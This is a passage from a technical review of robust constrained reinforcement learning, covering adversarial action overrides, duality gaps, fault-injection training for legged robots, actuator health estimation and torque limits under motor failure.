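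This happens because the single adversary changes its behaviour as λ changes. With separate adversaries, each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so the dual problem is convex and has no false minimum. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) says that the standard multiplier method fails in this setting because the two worst cases differ.

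Training only a cost-maximizing adversary protects the limit but gives no worst-case guarantee on reward. Queeney and Benosman did this with PR-MDP overrides, as did *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023). The latter notes that such an adversary also causes extra cost during training. In its four-legged robot tasks, adversarial training produced almost no cost at deployment but the highest total cost of any method during training. That training cost matters little in a simulator but could rule out training on hardware.

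Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a single adversary that attacks the Lagrangian. They update the policy by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that limits the size of each update, here by penalizing the difference between the new and old action probabilities. The adversary updates the transition model in the same way, within the uncertainty set. With exact gradients, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates. When the method estimates values from samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3), where N is the number of samples.

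These guarantees have two weaknesses in a safety argument. The bound on cost applies to the models that the adversary chose during training, and in the warehouse there might be no collisions at all under those models. The analysis also assumes that for every model in the set, some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, and it states that the duality gap is then zero. But the safe policy may differ from model to model. For example, if a motor may be wired backwards, each wiring could have a safe policy, but there may be no single policy that is safe for both.

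The sample-based result also requires a very small uncertainty set. With γ = 0.99 and one cost limit, the theorem allows transition probabilities to differ from the nominal ones by only on the order of 5 × 10⁻⁹ divided by the logarithm of the number of actions. Even an override probability of 0.01 can change them by far more.

The experiments don't depend on these assumptions. In one, the algorithms balanced a pole on a cart under a limit on the cart's speed, and the tests distorted the dynamics in up to 16 directions at 11 levels. The score is the return minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. After 200,000 training steps, the lowest average score in any test environment was 12.3 for the robust method and −17.8 for the same method without robust training. An older algorithm scored 21.9 with robust training and 21.6 without it, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than robustness in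 this task. In an inventory task, the robust method scored worse on average than its non-robust counterpart, −932 to −838, though a variant with a modified multiplier matched the non-robust score.

Bossens and Nitanda also list an earlier method, RC-PO, that computes separate worst cases for the return and the constraint. Using separate worst cases is the safer starting point for an action-robust CMDP. The actor-critic method AR-DDPG can be extended to this case by adding a second critic and a second adversary. The reward critic's target uses the adversary that lowers reward, and the cost critic's target uses the one that raises cost. Both critics can learn from the same stored steps if those steps include overrides from both adversaries.

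### When strong duality fails

Separate adversaries correct the value assigned to an override, but a multiplier can still fail to find the best policy. The difficulty concerns the order in which the engineer chooses the policy and the multiplier, whereas strong duality in an unconstrained PR-MDP concerns the order in which the controller and adversary choose. Grand-Clément proves this strong duality by applying a minimax theorem to one step of the Bellman equation at a time, with a single value function. An action-robust CMDP has separate value functions for reward and cost, each with its own worst-case model, so the proof does not apply to the choice of multiplier.

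For an ordinary CMDP, strong duality holds because any mixture of two occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that this argument fails when the worst transition model differs between policies.

Ma and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, A and B. The system earns a reward of 1 for each step in A, and the constraint requires it to spend enough time in B. From A, one action always keeps the system in A, and the other moves it to B with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B, the system always returns to A. The model with the highest probability of moving is the worst for reward, and the model with the lowest is the worst for the constraint.

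The paper's example of the duality gap requires a discounted time in B of at least 1, which is infeasible because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 with the example's other numbers (γ = 0.5). If the requirement is lowered to 0.1, which is feasible, the best policy that uses only the current state guarantees a reward of 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. The gap is smaller than in the paper, but strong duality still fails.

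This counterexample doesn't cover PR-MDPs, because only one of its two actions is uncertain, while in a PR-MDP an override is equally likely whichever action the controller chooses. The following example, which does not come from a published proof, shows that strong duality can also fail with overrides.

A robot comes to two doors in turn and can go or stay at each. If it goes through both, it earns a reward of 1 but incurs a cost of 1, because someone is working in the room beyond. If it stays at either door, the run ends with no reward and no cost. Let ρ be 0.1 and B be 0.25. The adversary that lowers reward always makes the robot stay, while the one that raises cost always makes it go.

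If the robot chooses to go with probability x at the first door and y at the second, the worst-case values are

reward: (0.9x)(0.9y)

cost: (0.9x + 0.1)(0.9y + 0.1)

For a given reward, the cost is lowest when x and y are equal. The limit then allows x = y = 0.44, which guarantees a reward of 0.16. The robot can do better by tossing a weighted coin before the first door and remembering the result.

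| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at both doors | 0 | 0.01 |
| Go at both doors | 0.81 | 1 |
| Choose afresh at each door, going with probability 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toss once, then go at both with probability 0.24 or stay at both | 0.196 | 0.25 |

The dual value is also 0.196, so policies that use only the current state have a gap of 0.036. Memory helps because an override can push the robot through the first door after it has decided to stay. A robot that remembers its decision will also try to stay at the second door, whereas one without memory may go through.

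The same remedy works for other uncertainty sets. If a controller randomly picks one of two policies at the start and keeps to it, its guaranteed reward is at least the weighted average of the two policies' guarantees, and its worst-case cost is at most the weighted average of their worst-case costs. Both bounds hold even if the adversary sees which policy was picked. Mixing policies this way can therefore achieve at least the dual value when some policy stays strictly within budget. Ma and colleagues also mention a 2024 proof that strong duality holds for a different class of policies.

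An engineer can thus save two policies during training, one within budget and one above it, and pick one at random at the start of each run. The drawback, as in the ledge example, is that the policy above the budget still carries its full risk in any run that uses it.

The two-door example also shows why fixing the multiplier doesn't reduce the problem to an ordinary one. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* notes that robust value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, cannot find the best policy for the Lagrangian even when λ is known. With λ = 0.7, going at the second door raises the Lagrangian by 0.18 if the robot always tries to go at the first door, but lowers it by 0.014 if the robot goes at the first door only 20 percent of the time. The best action at the second door therefore depends on the policy at the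 first, but a Bellman equation accounts only for what happens from the current state onward.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a multiplier method might still converge to the best policy despite a duality gap. But an engineer can no longer treat the dual value as the return that the final policy guarantees, and should measure that policy's worst-case reward and cost directly.

### A penalty that applies only above the limit

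Ganguly and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with a rectified penalty, which is zero for any policy within budget. In the present notation, the objective is

max over π of ( min over ν of [ J_r(π, ν) − λ max(0, J_c(π, ν) − B) ] )

where λ is a large fixed number. This objective needs only one adversary. If no adversary can push the policy over budget, the penalty is always zero, and the adversary can do no more than minimize the reward. If some adversary can exceed the budget, a large λ makes that the most damaging attack.

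How large λ must be depends on the task. In the warehouse, the best policy takes the busy aisle half the time and has a worst-case cost of 0.05. With λ = 6, the robot can take that aisle 75 percent of the time, at a worst-case cost of 0.075. With λ = 30, the share falls to about 54 percent and the cost to 0.054. The worst-case cost approaches the 0.05 limit only as λ grows, so an engineer who must stay within that limit should train with a slightly lower one.

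The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, is for systems whose dynamics are unknown. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions, along with a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. At the start of every episode, it chooses two policies:

1. The controller's policy maximizes the penalized objective under the most favourable dynamics that are consistent with the data. This leads it to explore where the model is uncertain.
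2. The adversary's policy minimizes the same objective under the least favourable dynamics, given the controller's policy.

Both then act on the real system, and the algorithm updates the model with the results. In the experiments, the model is a group of neural networks, and the disagreement between them measures the uncertainty.

Ganguly and colleagues bound the regret and the total violation over T episodes. If the dynamics are easy enough to learn, both totals grow more slowly than T, so their averages per episode approach zero. The violation counts only the amount above the limit in each episode, so a safe episode can't offset an unsafe one. But it is measured against the adversary that the algorithm chose for that episode, and during learning this adversary may be weaker than the true worst case.

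The bounds also grow exponentially with episode length H, through a factor C^H, where C depends on how strongly small changes in the state and actions affect the next state. For C = 2 and H = 100, the factor is about 10³⁰. The theorem shows that the method eventually works, but the bounds are too large to help an engineer decide how many episodes to run.

Ganguly and colleagues compare RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, a version without a cost limit, on two standard tasks:

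- *CartPole.* The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30 on the total. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and remained above the limit after about 1,000 episodes.
- *Pendulum.* Each step with the pendulum below a height of 0.7 costs 1. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit, while RH-UCRL earned more reward but exceeded the limit throughout the evaluation.

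On CartPole, staying near the centre also keeps the cart from running off the track, so the limit and the reward hardly conflict. Pendulum is the more informative test because staying safe reduced the reward there. In both tasks the adversary changed velocities or angles directly, not the actions, so the results don't measure robustness to overrides or blending. The experiments also didn't include a Lagrangian method for comparison, so they don't show how much the rectified penalty contributes.

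RHC-UCRL considers only deterministic policies. On the two-route example with a limit of 0.05, it would have to take the safe route once λ exceeded about 7.6 and lose the extra 0.14 of reward that a random choice provides.

### Correcting reward and cost in turn

Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers and penalties altogether. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), never adds reward and cost together. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case cost separately and then takes one of three steps:

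1. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance δ, it updates the policy to lower the worst-case cost.
2. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is more than δ below a stored target, it updates the policy to raise the worst-case reward.
3. If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

The third step in the printed pseudocode doesn't change the policy, so with exact estimates the next round would repeat that step and the algorithm would stall. Anyone implementing RRPO should check that the code also raises the reward at this point.

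An earlier method, CRPO, also alternates between optimizing reward and cost, but it picks its final policy at random from those it marked as acceptable. RRPO returns the best policy it saved. In the experiments, the reward of RRPO's final policy varied much less than that of a robust version of CRPO.

After T rounds, RRPO's guaranteed reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best possible, and it violates the limit by at most δ, which has the same form. The constant c is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two models in the uncertainty set, so more training does not remove the O(c) terms. Ma and colleagues added these terms in a corrected version of the paper after reviewers' comments exposed an error in the proof. They report that an alternative method, which searches for the highest achievable reward target, avoids the O(c) error but needs a number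 of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best policy, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO.

The size of c depends on the kind of adversary. The next-state distributions under two override adversaries differ by at most ρ, so c is at most 0.05 when ρ is 0.05. Under blending in a simulator without random noise, two different executed actions normally lead to different next states. The total variation distance is then 1, however small α is and however close the states are. The guarantee is therefore useful only for low-probability overrides, or for simulators noisy enough that neighbouring outcomes overlap.

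Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on three tasks. In a grid with slippery squares, it learned a longer path that stayed safe even when the robot slipped, while the non-robust CRPO took the shortest path. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the limit was on the car's speed. When gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the simulator's units, RRPO's cost was much lower than CRPO's.

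The third task, HalfCheetah with an energy limit, is more relevant to choosing between these methods. A robust method with no limit earned the most reward but used too much energy. Within the limit, RRPO earned more than a robust multiplier method. This result agrees with the duality argument, but one task isn't enough to tell whether the duality gap or the tuning of the multiplier caused the difference.

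### Checking whether the budget can be met

None of these methods can satisfy a limit that the adversary is able to break against every policy. The engineer can often detect such a limit before training by counting overrides. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and n the average number of additional costly steps that each override causes. If each costly step costs 1, a policy that causes no cost of its own still needs

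ρ H n ≤ B

Queeney and Benosman use episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 100 and an override probability of 0.05. Each episode has 50 overrides on average, so the budget allows an average of at most two costly steps per override. If the controller itself causes 20 costly steps, this limit falls to 1.6. For a discounted budget with long episodes, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, as in the earlier gearbox example.

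In the example joint, an override can quickly use up this allowance. Suppose the controller holds the link exactly at horizontal, and each step with the link below horizontal costs 1. An override of −12 newton-metres for one step gives the link a downward speed of about 0.44 radians per second. At full torque, the motor has only 2.2 newton-metres more than gravity requires, so it needs about 10 steps to stop the link and another 10 to raise it again. The override therefore causes about 20 costly steps, ten times the allowance.

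The controller can reduce this cost by holding the link higher. A single override lowers the link by about 0.024 radians, or 1.4 degrees, so a margin of that size would absorb it. But at ρ = 0.05 an override occurs every 20 steps on average, which is about as long as the recovery takes, so the effects of successive overrides will often add up and the controller needs a larger margin. If the link must also stay below an upper limit, there may not be enough room for that margin.

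For problems too complex to count by hand, the engineer can drop the reward and look for the lowest worst-case cost. For a PR-MDP, this cost satisfies

V_min(s) = (1 − ρ) min over a of Q_min(s, a) + ρ max over b of Q_min(s, b)

with Q_min(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V_min(s′)]. If V_min at the starting state is above B, no policy can meet the limit. This is an ordinary PR-MDP with −c as its reward, so the exact methods and convergence proofs for PR-MDPs apply to it.

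With neural networks, the engineer can estimate upper and lower bounds on V_min. If a policy's true worst-case cost is at most B, the budget is feasible. The engineer can also fix one adversary and find the lowest cost that any controller achieves against it. If that cost exceeds B, the budget is infeasible. Imperfect training weakens both tests, because a weak adversary makes a policy look safer than it is, and a badly trained controller makes an adversary look more harmful than it is.

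If the budget is infeasible, a Lagrange multiplier will keep rising during training, and the policy will earn less and less reward without meeting the limit. The engineer then has to change the task, for instance by lowering ρ if the measured disturbances justify it, fitting a stronger motor, or raising the budget.

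## Training on simulated faults and estimating actuator health

An adversary strong enough to switch off one motor can usually switch off all of them, which may leave no policy that can do the task. Fault injection avoids this. The engineer lists specific faults, the simulator imposes them during training, and the policy learns to infer the fault from how the robot moves. *Saving the Limping* (2022), an early example for four-legged robots, trained a policy on locked joints in simulation and then used it to control a real robot without further training.

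Three studies from 2026 use fault injection in different ways. FT-WBC, by Zhong and colleagues, controls a four-legged robot with an arm. Zhang and colleagues give the policy a joint-health vector that estimates the effectiveness k of every joint. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues train a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to keep walking when a joint loses power, partly by changing how fast it steps.

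### Choosing the faults and scheduling their severity

All three studies train policies on weakened motors, with power loss as the extreme case. They differ in which joints they weaken, how severely, and what the policy learns to estimate.

| | FT-WBC | Joint-health vector | Adaptive gait timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty joints | Usually all three joints of one leg | One or more joints | One random joint |
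| Values of k | 0 to 0.25 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0 | From 0.25 down to 0 |
| Recent readings used | 5 steps | 10 steps | 3 steps |
| Estimate | Probability that each joint is faulty | k of each joint | 32 numbers that summarize the robot's hidden condition |
| Hardware tests | Yes | No | Yes, on flat ground |

The description of FT-WBC leaves its sampling rule unclear. The appendix text gives 0.95 as the probability that a faulty episode weakens all three joints of one leg, but the appendix's list of settings gives it as the probability that an episode contains any fault. If the text is right, the paper doesn't specify how often the robot trains without a fault, or what happens in the other 5 percent of faulty episodes. If the list is right, only 5 percent of episodes are free of faults. Anyone reproducing the results has to look for the answer in the code.

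When a fault begins also matters. Gravina and colleagues start it at a random moment in each 20-second run, so the robot spends about half its training time healthy and practises both the failure and its aftermath. Zhang and colleagues normally keep their joint-health vector k fixed for the whole run. It can represent different degrees of damage, but their main tests don't include damage that worsens over time, which they leave to future work.

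A policy that faces complete power loss from the start may never learn to walk, so both hardware studies increase the severity gradually. In FT-WBC, the share of samples with k close to 0 rises from zero to 30 percent over the first 5,000 of 80,000 training iterations. Gravina and colleagues tie severity to performance. Each joint starts with k = 0.25 when faulty. If the robot follows its speed commands well enough with that joint faulty and does not fall, the joint's k drops by 0.0125 for the next run. After 20 successes, the joint has no power.

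Under this performance rule, the joints whose faults are hardest to compensate for may stay at milder faults throughout training, whereas an adversary would concentrate on those joints. An engineer who uses the rule should record the k that each joint reached by the end of training.

Neither hardware study tests moderate faults. Zhong and colleagues test weakened joints at k = 0.1 and k = 0, and Gravina and colleagues test complete power loss. Their results don't show how the policies handle a motor at half strength, which might be more common on an ageing robot.

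### Estimating the fault from recent readings

On a real robot, the policy has to infer k from how the joints respond to commands. A single reading is rarely enough, because a joint that is far from its target may be weak or may simply have received a new command. Gravina and colleagues varied the number of steps in their policy's input and found the largest improvement between one step and two. Part of this gain may be unrelated to faults, because their policy receives joint angles but not joint velocities, and a second step lets it estimate velocity.

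Training can use information that the deployed robot lacks. In an actor-critic method, the robot needs only the actor after training, so the critic can take the true fault as an input. Suppose a healthy robot has an expected return of 10 from some state and a robot with a dead knee has an expected return of 4. If the two are equally common, a critic that cannot distinguish them predicts 7. Every action of the healthy robot then looks 3 better than it should, and every action of the damaged one looks 3 worse. A critic given the fault predicts 10 and 4, so the remaining differences between return and prediction reflect the actions.

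Gravina and colleagues use this arrangement. One network compresses the true fault, the motor torques and other hidden quantities into 32 numbers for the critic, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the actor's last three readings. Zhang and colleagues give the critic only the estimated health. They train their estimator, HealthNet, to minimize the average squared error

(1/J) × sum over joints j of (estimated k_j − true k_j)²

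where J is the number of joints. Zhong and colleagues train their estimator in a similar way, but on labels that mark each joint as healthy or faulty without its severity. Early in training, the estimates are close to random guesses, so the actor uses the true labels for the first 3,000 iterations. In a simulated test, the trained estimator identified the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps.

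*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagnosis to switch between networks that specialize in different faults. Its policy performed about as well as a single network of similar size on a healthy robot, and its advantage grew as the faults became more severe. However, a wrong diagnosis activates the wrong network.

Some faults also look exactly like other changes. If friction is negligible, the example joint with commanded torque a obeys

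angular acceleration = (k/m) × a/l² − (g/l) sin θ

The motion depends only on the ratio k/m, so a motor weakened to k = 0.9 with a 2-kilogram weight moves exactly like a healthy motor with a 2.22-kilogram weight. No history of angles and commands can distinguish them. The same commands work for tracking an angle in both cases, but the difference matters when there is a torque limit. A command of 9.5 newton-metres produces 8.55 in the weakened motor, which is within the gearbox limit of 9 from the earlier example, but the healthy motor delivers the full 9.5, which exceeds it. Distinguishing the two requires another measurement, such as the torque at the joint.

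### What the experiments found

Zhong and colleagues compared FT-WBC with Robo-Duet, a controller for the same kind of robot that is not designed to handle faults. They also removed, in turn, the fault estimator and a posture module that changes body tilts that would put weight on the damaged leg. In simulation, the robot walked at 0.4 metres per second and then moved its arm to a series of targets. The table gives the percentage of trials without a fall, averaged over six faulty joints.

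| Controller | k = 0.1 | k = 0 | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Duet | 37.5 | 29.4 | 56.2 |
| FT-WBC without the estimator | 67.7 | 52.5 | 76.1 |
| FT-WBC without the posture module | 90.2 | 70.3 | 87.0 |
| FT-WBC | 91.8 | 80.8 | 91.1 |

The estimator makes the larger difference, while the posture module matters mainly when a joint has lost all power. The result for locked joints is notable because training included only weakened ones, but the test is easier than the change of fault type suggests. A locked joint, at least as simulated here, still helps to hold the robot up. All four controllers fell less often with a locked joint than with a dead one, including Robo-Duet, which had trained on neither.

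The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table 50, 75 or 90 centimetres high. Zhong and colleagues ran 20 trials for each height and type of fault. With partial weakening, the robot stayed up in 59 of 60 trials and completed the placement in 53. The corresponding counts were 55 and 47 with power loss, and 50 and 39 with a locked joint. The robot did worst with a locked joint and the highest table, falling in 6 of 20 trials and completing 9 placements. These trials show that the policy transfers to hardware, but they had no comparison controller, so the evidence that the estimator and the posture module help comes only from the simulations.

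Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a policy trained on the same faults, with the same algorithm and training budget, but without the health estimate. This comparison better isolates the estimate's effect. They averaged each result over many combinations of faulty joints and three random seeds.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fault training, no estimate | Fault training with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
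| Go2 (four legs), flat ground, return | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground, return | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground, return | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes, success rate | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults helped only a little by itself. Some of the gain from adding the estimator could come from the longer history, because the estimator receives the last ten steps while the policy without it receives only the current observation. A fairer comparison would give both policies the same ten steps. FT-WBC is better evidence that an explicit estimate helps, since its leg policy already receives 30 steps of readings.

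Zhang and colleagues also replaced the separate estimates with a single estimate of the robot's overall health. Performance fell to 82 percent of the full method's, and to 75 percent when the policy received no health estimate. Identifying which joint is weak therefore improves performance beyond what an overall health estimate provides.

The health-aware policy beat ordinary training in 94 percent of the fault conditions on Go2, 84 percent on Cassie and 82 percent on the robot arm. The walking results depend on the fault model, in which a joint with k = 0 holds its default pose instead of going limp. This may explain how Cassie still earned an average return of 40.5 with six to eight damaged joints, compared with 3.9 after ordinary training.

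Gravina and colleagues compared their policy with versions that lacked either the history or the training signal from the critic's 32 numbers, and with an "oracle" that was given the true fault. In simulation, 1,024 robots each walked over stepped terrain for 5 seconds, lost power in a random joint and then had to keep going for another 20 seconds. The full method performed closest to the oracle, and knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. The study doesn't compare these policies with one trained without faults or with one trained against an adversary.

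The adjustable step rate is useful because a heavy robot lacks the spare torque for quick corrective steps. In a test with a dead front knee, the policy stepped faster while one leg supported the robot and slower while two did. A policy without an adjustable step rate also switched to walking on three legs, but its foot contacts were less regular and its healthy joints accelerated more sharply. On hardware, the robot kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power. Gravina and colleagues don't report a success rate for these trials.

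### Fault injection compared with an adversary

Adversarial training requires the designer to set the adversary's strength and perhaps a limit on how many motors it can attack. Fault injection requires a list of faults, a simulation of each, and a choice of how often and how severely they occur. An error in any of these affects both the policy and the estimator.

*Average or worst case.* If p is the distribution from which the simulator draws the fault f, training looks for

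max over π of E[ J_r(π, f) ], with f drawn from p

Suppose there are twelve possible faults. One policy survives 90 percent of the time with eleven of them and 30 percent with the twelfth, while another survives 80 percent of the time with every fault. Training on equally likely faults would favor the first policy, which averages 85 percent, while a worst-case objective would favor the second. Averages can also obscure weak cases in reported results. FT-WBC survives 80.8 percent of the time on average with a dead joint, but 67.2 percent when that joint is the front left calf.

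The adversary described earlier, which chooses from a list of faults, combines the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that selected damage this way.

An action adversary's guarantee covers any fault that the adversary can reproduce, even one the engineer didn't anticipate. Fault injection offers no such guarantee, and success on one fault absent from training, such as FT-WBC's locked joints, is weak evidence of success on others. An estimator trained only on weakened motors could give wrong estimates when there are delays, sensor faults or intermittent power. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes another option, developed by Cully and colleagues, in which a damaged robot searches a collection of precomputed behaviours for one that still works.

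### Relearning the controller after the fault

Another approach, from control theory, is to change the controller after the fault occurs. The master's thesis *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha, 2026) tests this in a linear simulation of an F-16 fighter whose elevator, the surface that controls pitch, loses 50 percent of its effectiveness.

The starting point is H∞ control, which is also a game between a controller and a disturbance. The controller minimizes the running total of tracking error and control effort, while the disturbance maximizes that total minus a penalty on its own size. For a linear system, the best controller multiplies each part of the state by a fixed number, called a gain. Calculating the gains normally requires a model of the aircraft, and a fault makes that model inaccurate.

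Integral reinforcement learning finds the gains from flight data instead. It uses a continuous-time form of the Bellman equation:

value at time t = cost accumulated from t to t + T + value at time t + T

Each short stretch of flight supplies one such equation. With enough equations, least squares gives both the value function and improved gains, and repeating the calculation brings the gains closer to optimal.

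The thesis compares two schedules. With the off-policy schedule, the aircraft flew for 15 seconds with the old controller, and the algorithm then made six updates from the stored data before changing any gains on the aircraft. The on-policy schedule updated the controller in use every 2.5 seconds, also six times. Both ended very close to the gains calculated from an exact model of the damaged aircraft. But the first on-policy update made the simulated aircraft unstable, and its motion grew until later updates corrected it. Some of the off-policy updates also produced unstable gains, but the aircraft never flew with them.

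The adapted controller took 465 milliseconds to respond to a pitch command, compared with 217 for the original controller on the healthy aircraft. This slowdown was partly a design choice, since the thesis halves the penalties on tracking error and the other states to suit the weaker elevator. The original controller still tracked commands well after the fault, but according to the thesis it exceeded the elevator's rate limit. The learning method doesn't include that limit, so the engineer has to adjust the penalties until the controller stays within it.

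This approach doesn't need a list of faults to train on, but the thesis assumes that the time of the fault is known and that the old controller keeps the damaged aircraft stable while data accumulate. The engineer also needs some knowledge of the aircraft to design test signals that reveal its dynamics. Fifteen seconds may be acceptable for an aircraft that remains stable, but a walking robot could fall within one second.

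If a joint motor produces only half the commanded output (k = 0.5), a good health estimate could be enough, because the controller could compensate by doubling its commands within the actuator's limits.

### What a fault does to torque limits

A fault can make a safety limit impossible to meet even if the policy responds perfectly. Suppose that four legs share a robot's weight evenly and one fails completely. Each remaining leg must then carry a third of the weight instead of a quarter, which is a third more than before. If the posture stays the same, joint torque rises in the same proportion. A torque limit 20 percent above the normal load lets each leg carry at most 30 percent of the weight, so three legs can carry only 90 percent of it. In general, if m of N legs fail, an even load requires a limit of at least

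N / (N − m) times the normal load

An even split also requires the robot to move its body. If the feet form a rectangle with the centre of mass above its middle, losing the front left leg puts all the weight on the front right and rear left legs, which doubles their load and leaves the robot on the verge of tipping over. To load the three remaining legs equally, the centre of mass must move away from the failed leg by a sixth of the rectangle's length and a sixth of its width. With feet 50 centimetres apart lengthwise and 30 sideways, that is about 8 centimetres back and 5 to the right. Turrisi and colleagues add a reward for keeping the centre of mass above the area between the healthy feet when one leg has failed.

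The load on each leg changes as the robot walks, but over a steady stride the average loads must still add up to the robot's weight. These averages matter because heat builds up over many strides. Heating in a motor's windings grows with the square of torque, so a third more torque produces about 78 percent more heat.

Even healthy robots can operate close to their thermal limits. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* that a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kilograms overheated and stopped after about 7 minutes with an ordinary policy. A policy that received motor temperatures and was rewarded for keeping them within limits kept the robot running for over 27 minutes.

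A discounted cost on overheating would have almost no effect on training, because a 7-minute delay is 21,000 steps at 50 steps a second. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* by predicting the temperature at which each motor will eventually settle. The prediction depends on squared torque and joint speed averaged over the gait, so it responds within one gait cycle. It could also serve as a cost in a CMDP.

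The robot may be able to make the 20 percent torque limit feasible by changing its posture. The torque at a knee is roughly the force on the foot times the horizontal distance between foot and knee. Straightening the legs to shorten that distance by 10 percent lowers the torque from 1.33 to 1.2 times normal, which is the limit. Putting down a payload that makes up a tenth of the total weight has the same effect.

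A damaged leg may also remain useful. If it can still carry 10 percent of the weight, the other three only have to carry 30 percent each. In FT-WBC's reaching tests, a leg whose calf motor had a quarter of its normal strength carried 20 percent of the load, compared with 31 percent under Robo-Duet. A leg with no power at the thigh still carried 39 percent, because the robot was reaching down on that side.

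An engineer who adds torque limits to fault training should therefore set a budget for each fault:

max over π of E[ J_r(π, f) ] subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ B_f for every fault f

A single budget for the average over all runs could be met even when the few runs with a fault violate the limit. A single Lagrange multiplier would also keep growing if the limit were infeasible under one fault, which would increase the penalty on torque in every run, including the healthy ones. If no posture or slower gait can meet a fault's budget, the engineer has to decide whether the robot may exceed the limit briefly or should lie down and stop.

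No published study seems to train a policy with torque limits as costs and then test it with faulty actuators. The closest work imposes such limits on legged robots. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), the cost is the amount by which a joint's torque exceeds its limit. *CaT* (2024) measures how much of the time any joint of a real robot exceeds its torque limit on stairs, a slope and a high platform.

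*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) sets the threshold for its torque cost at 70 percent of the joint's limit. If a fault increased the load on a joint already at this threshold by a third, the joint's torque would rise to about 93 percent of its limit. The motor could still deliver that torque, but every step at that level would count as a violation. A policy trained to avoid the cost might therefore let the robot fall even though its motors could hold it up.

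## Testing whether action robustness carries over to changed physical parameters

A policy that withstands disturbed actions may still fail when the motors are healthy but the robot or its surroundings have changed, such as with a heavier load, a longer link or a slippery floor. The worst-case return from adversarial training is guaranteed after such a change only if some adversary could make the original robot move in exactly the same way. For any other change, engineers have to rely on tests.

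### Which changes an action adversary can imitate

Take a cart of mass M on a level, frictionless track, with a motor that can push it with a force of up to F. If a is the command as a fraction of that force, the cart obeys

acceleration = a F / M

With 25 percent more mass, the acceleration becomes a F / (1.25 M) = 0.8 a F / M. A motor with effectiveness k = 0.8 would have the same effect on the original cart, so an NR-MDP covers the heavier cart if α is at least 0.1. A change like this is called matched because some change in the control input could reproduce it.

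A cart that is 20 percent lighter accelerates 1.25 times as fast under the same force. To match it at full command, the original cart would need 125 percent of the motor's maximum force, which no executed action can supply. The lighter cart is therefore outside the set of changes the adversary can produce, however large α is. With α = 0.1, the adversary can match the lighter cart's acceleration only for commands up to 29 percent of the maximum. The guarantee would cover the lighter cart only if the policy never commanded more than that.

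Without friction, the swinging link from the earlier sections behaves like the cart when its weight changes. Lengthening the link is more complicated, because length affects gravity and inertia differently. For a link that is 10 percent longer, the original link would need an executed torque of

τ / 1.21 + 0.89 sin θ

newton-metres to move in the same way, where τ is the commanded torque. Torque can reproduce this change too, so it is matched, and blending covers it if α is at least about 0.124. But at that strength the adversary can prevent any policy from holding the link horizontal, which is possible only below about 0.09. The longer link itself needs only 10.8 of the available 12 newton-metres. The guarantee is useless here, even though the changed body could do the task.

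Now put a pole on the cart, hinged at the bottom and with its mass at the top. If θ is the pole's angle from upright and l its length, then

l × angular acceleration = g sin θ − cart acceleration × cos θ

Suppose the pole is one metre long, leans by 0.1 radians and is momentarily at rest, while the motor keeps the cart from accelerating. The pole's angular acceleration is 0.98 radians per second squared, and it would be 0.78 if the pole were 1.25 metres long. To reduce the original pole's angular acceleration to 0.78, an adversary would have to accelerate the cart by 0.20 metres per second squared, whereas the cart with the longer pole does not accelerate. One motor cannot reproduce both the pole's motion and the cart's, so the change in length is unmatched and no action adversary covers it.

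If the hinge has no friction, the pole's equation contains neither the cart's mass nor the pole's, so changing either mass is a matched change. The same machine can therefore have both matched and unmatched parameters.

For a robot arm bolted to a table, with a motor at every joint, changes in link mass, link length and joint friction are all matched, because the motor torques can produce any combination of joint accelerations. A walking robot is more like the cart and pole. No motor connects its torso to the ground, so while its feet are in the air, the legs can turn the torso only by pushing against it. If the torso becomes heavier or longer, the same leg movement turns it by a different amount.

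| Change | Matched? | Does blending cover it? |
|---|---|---|
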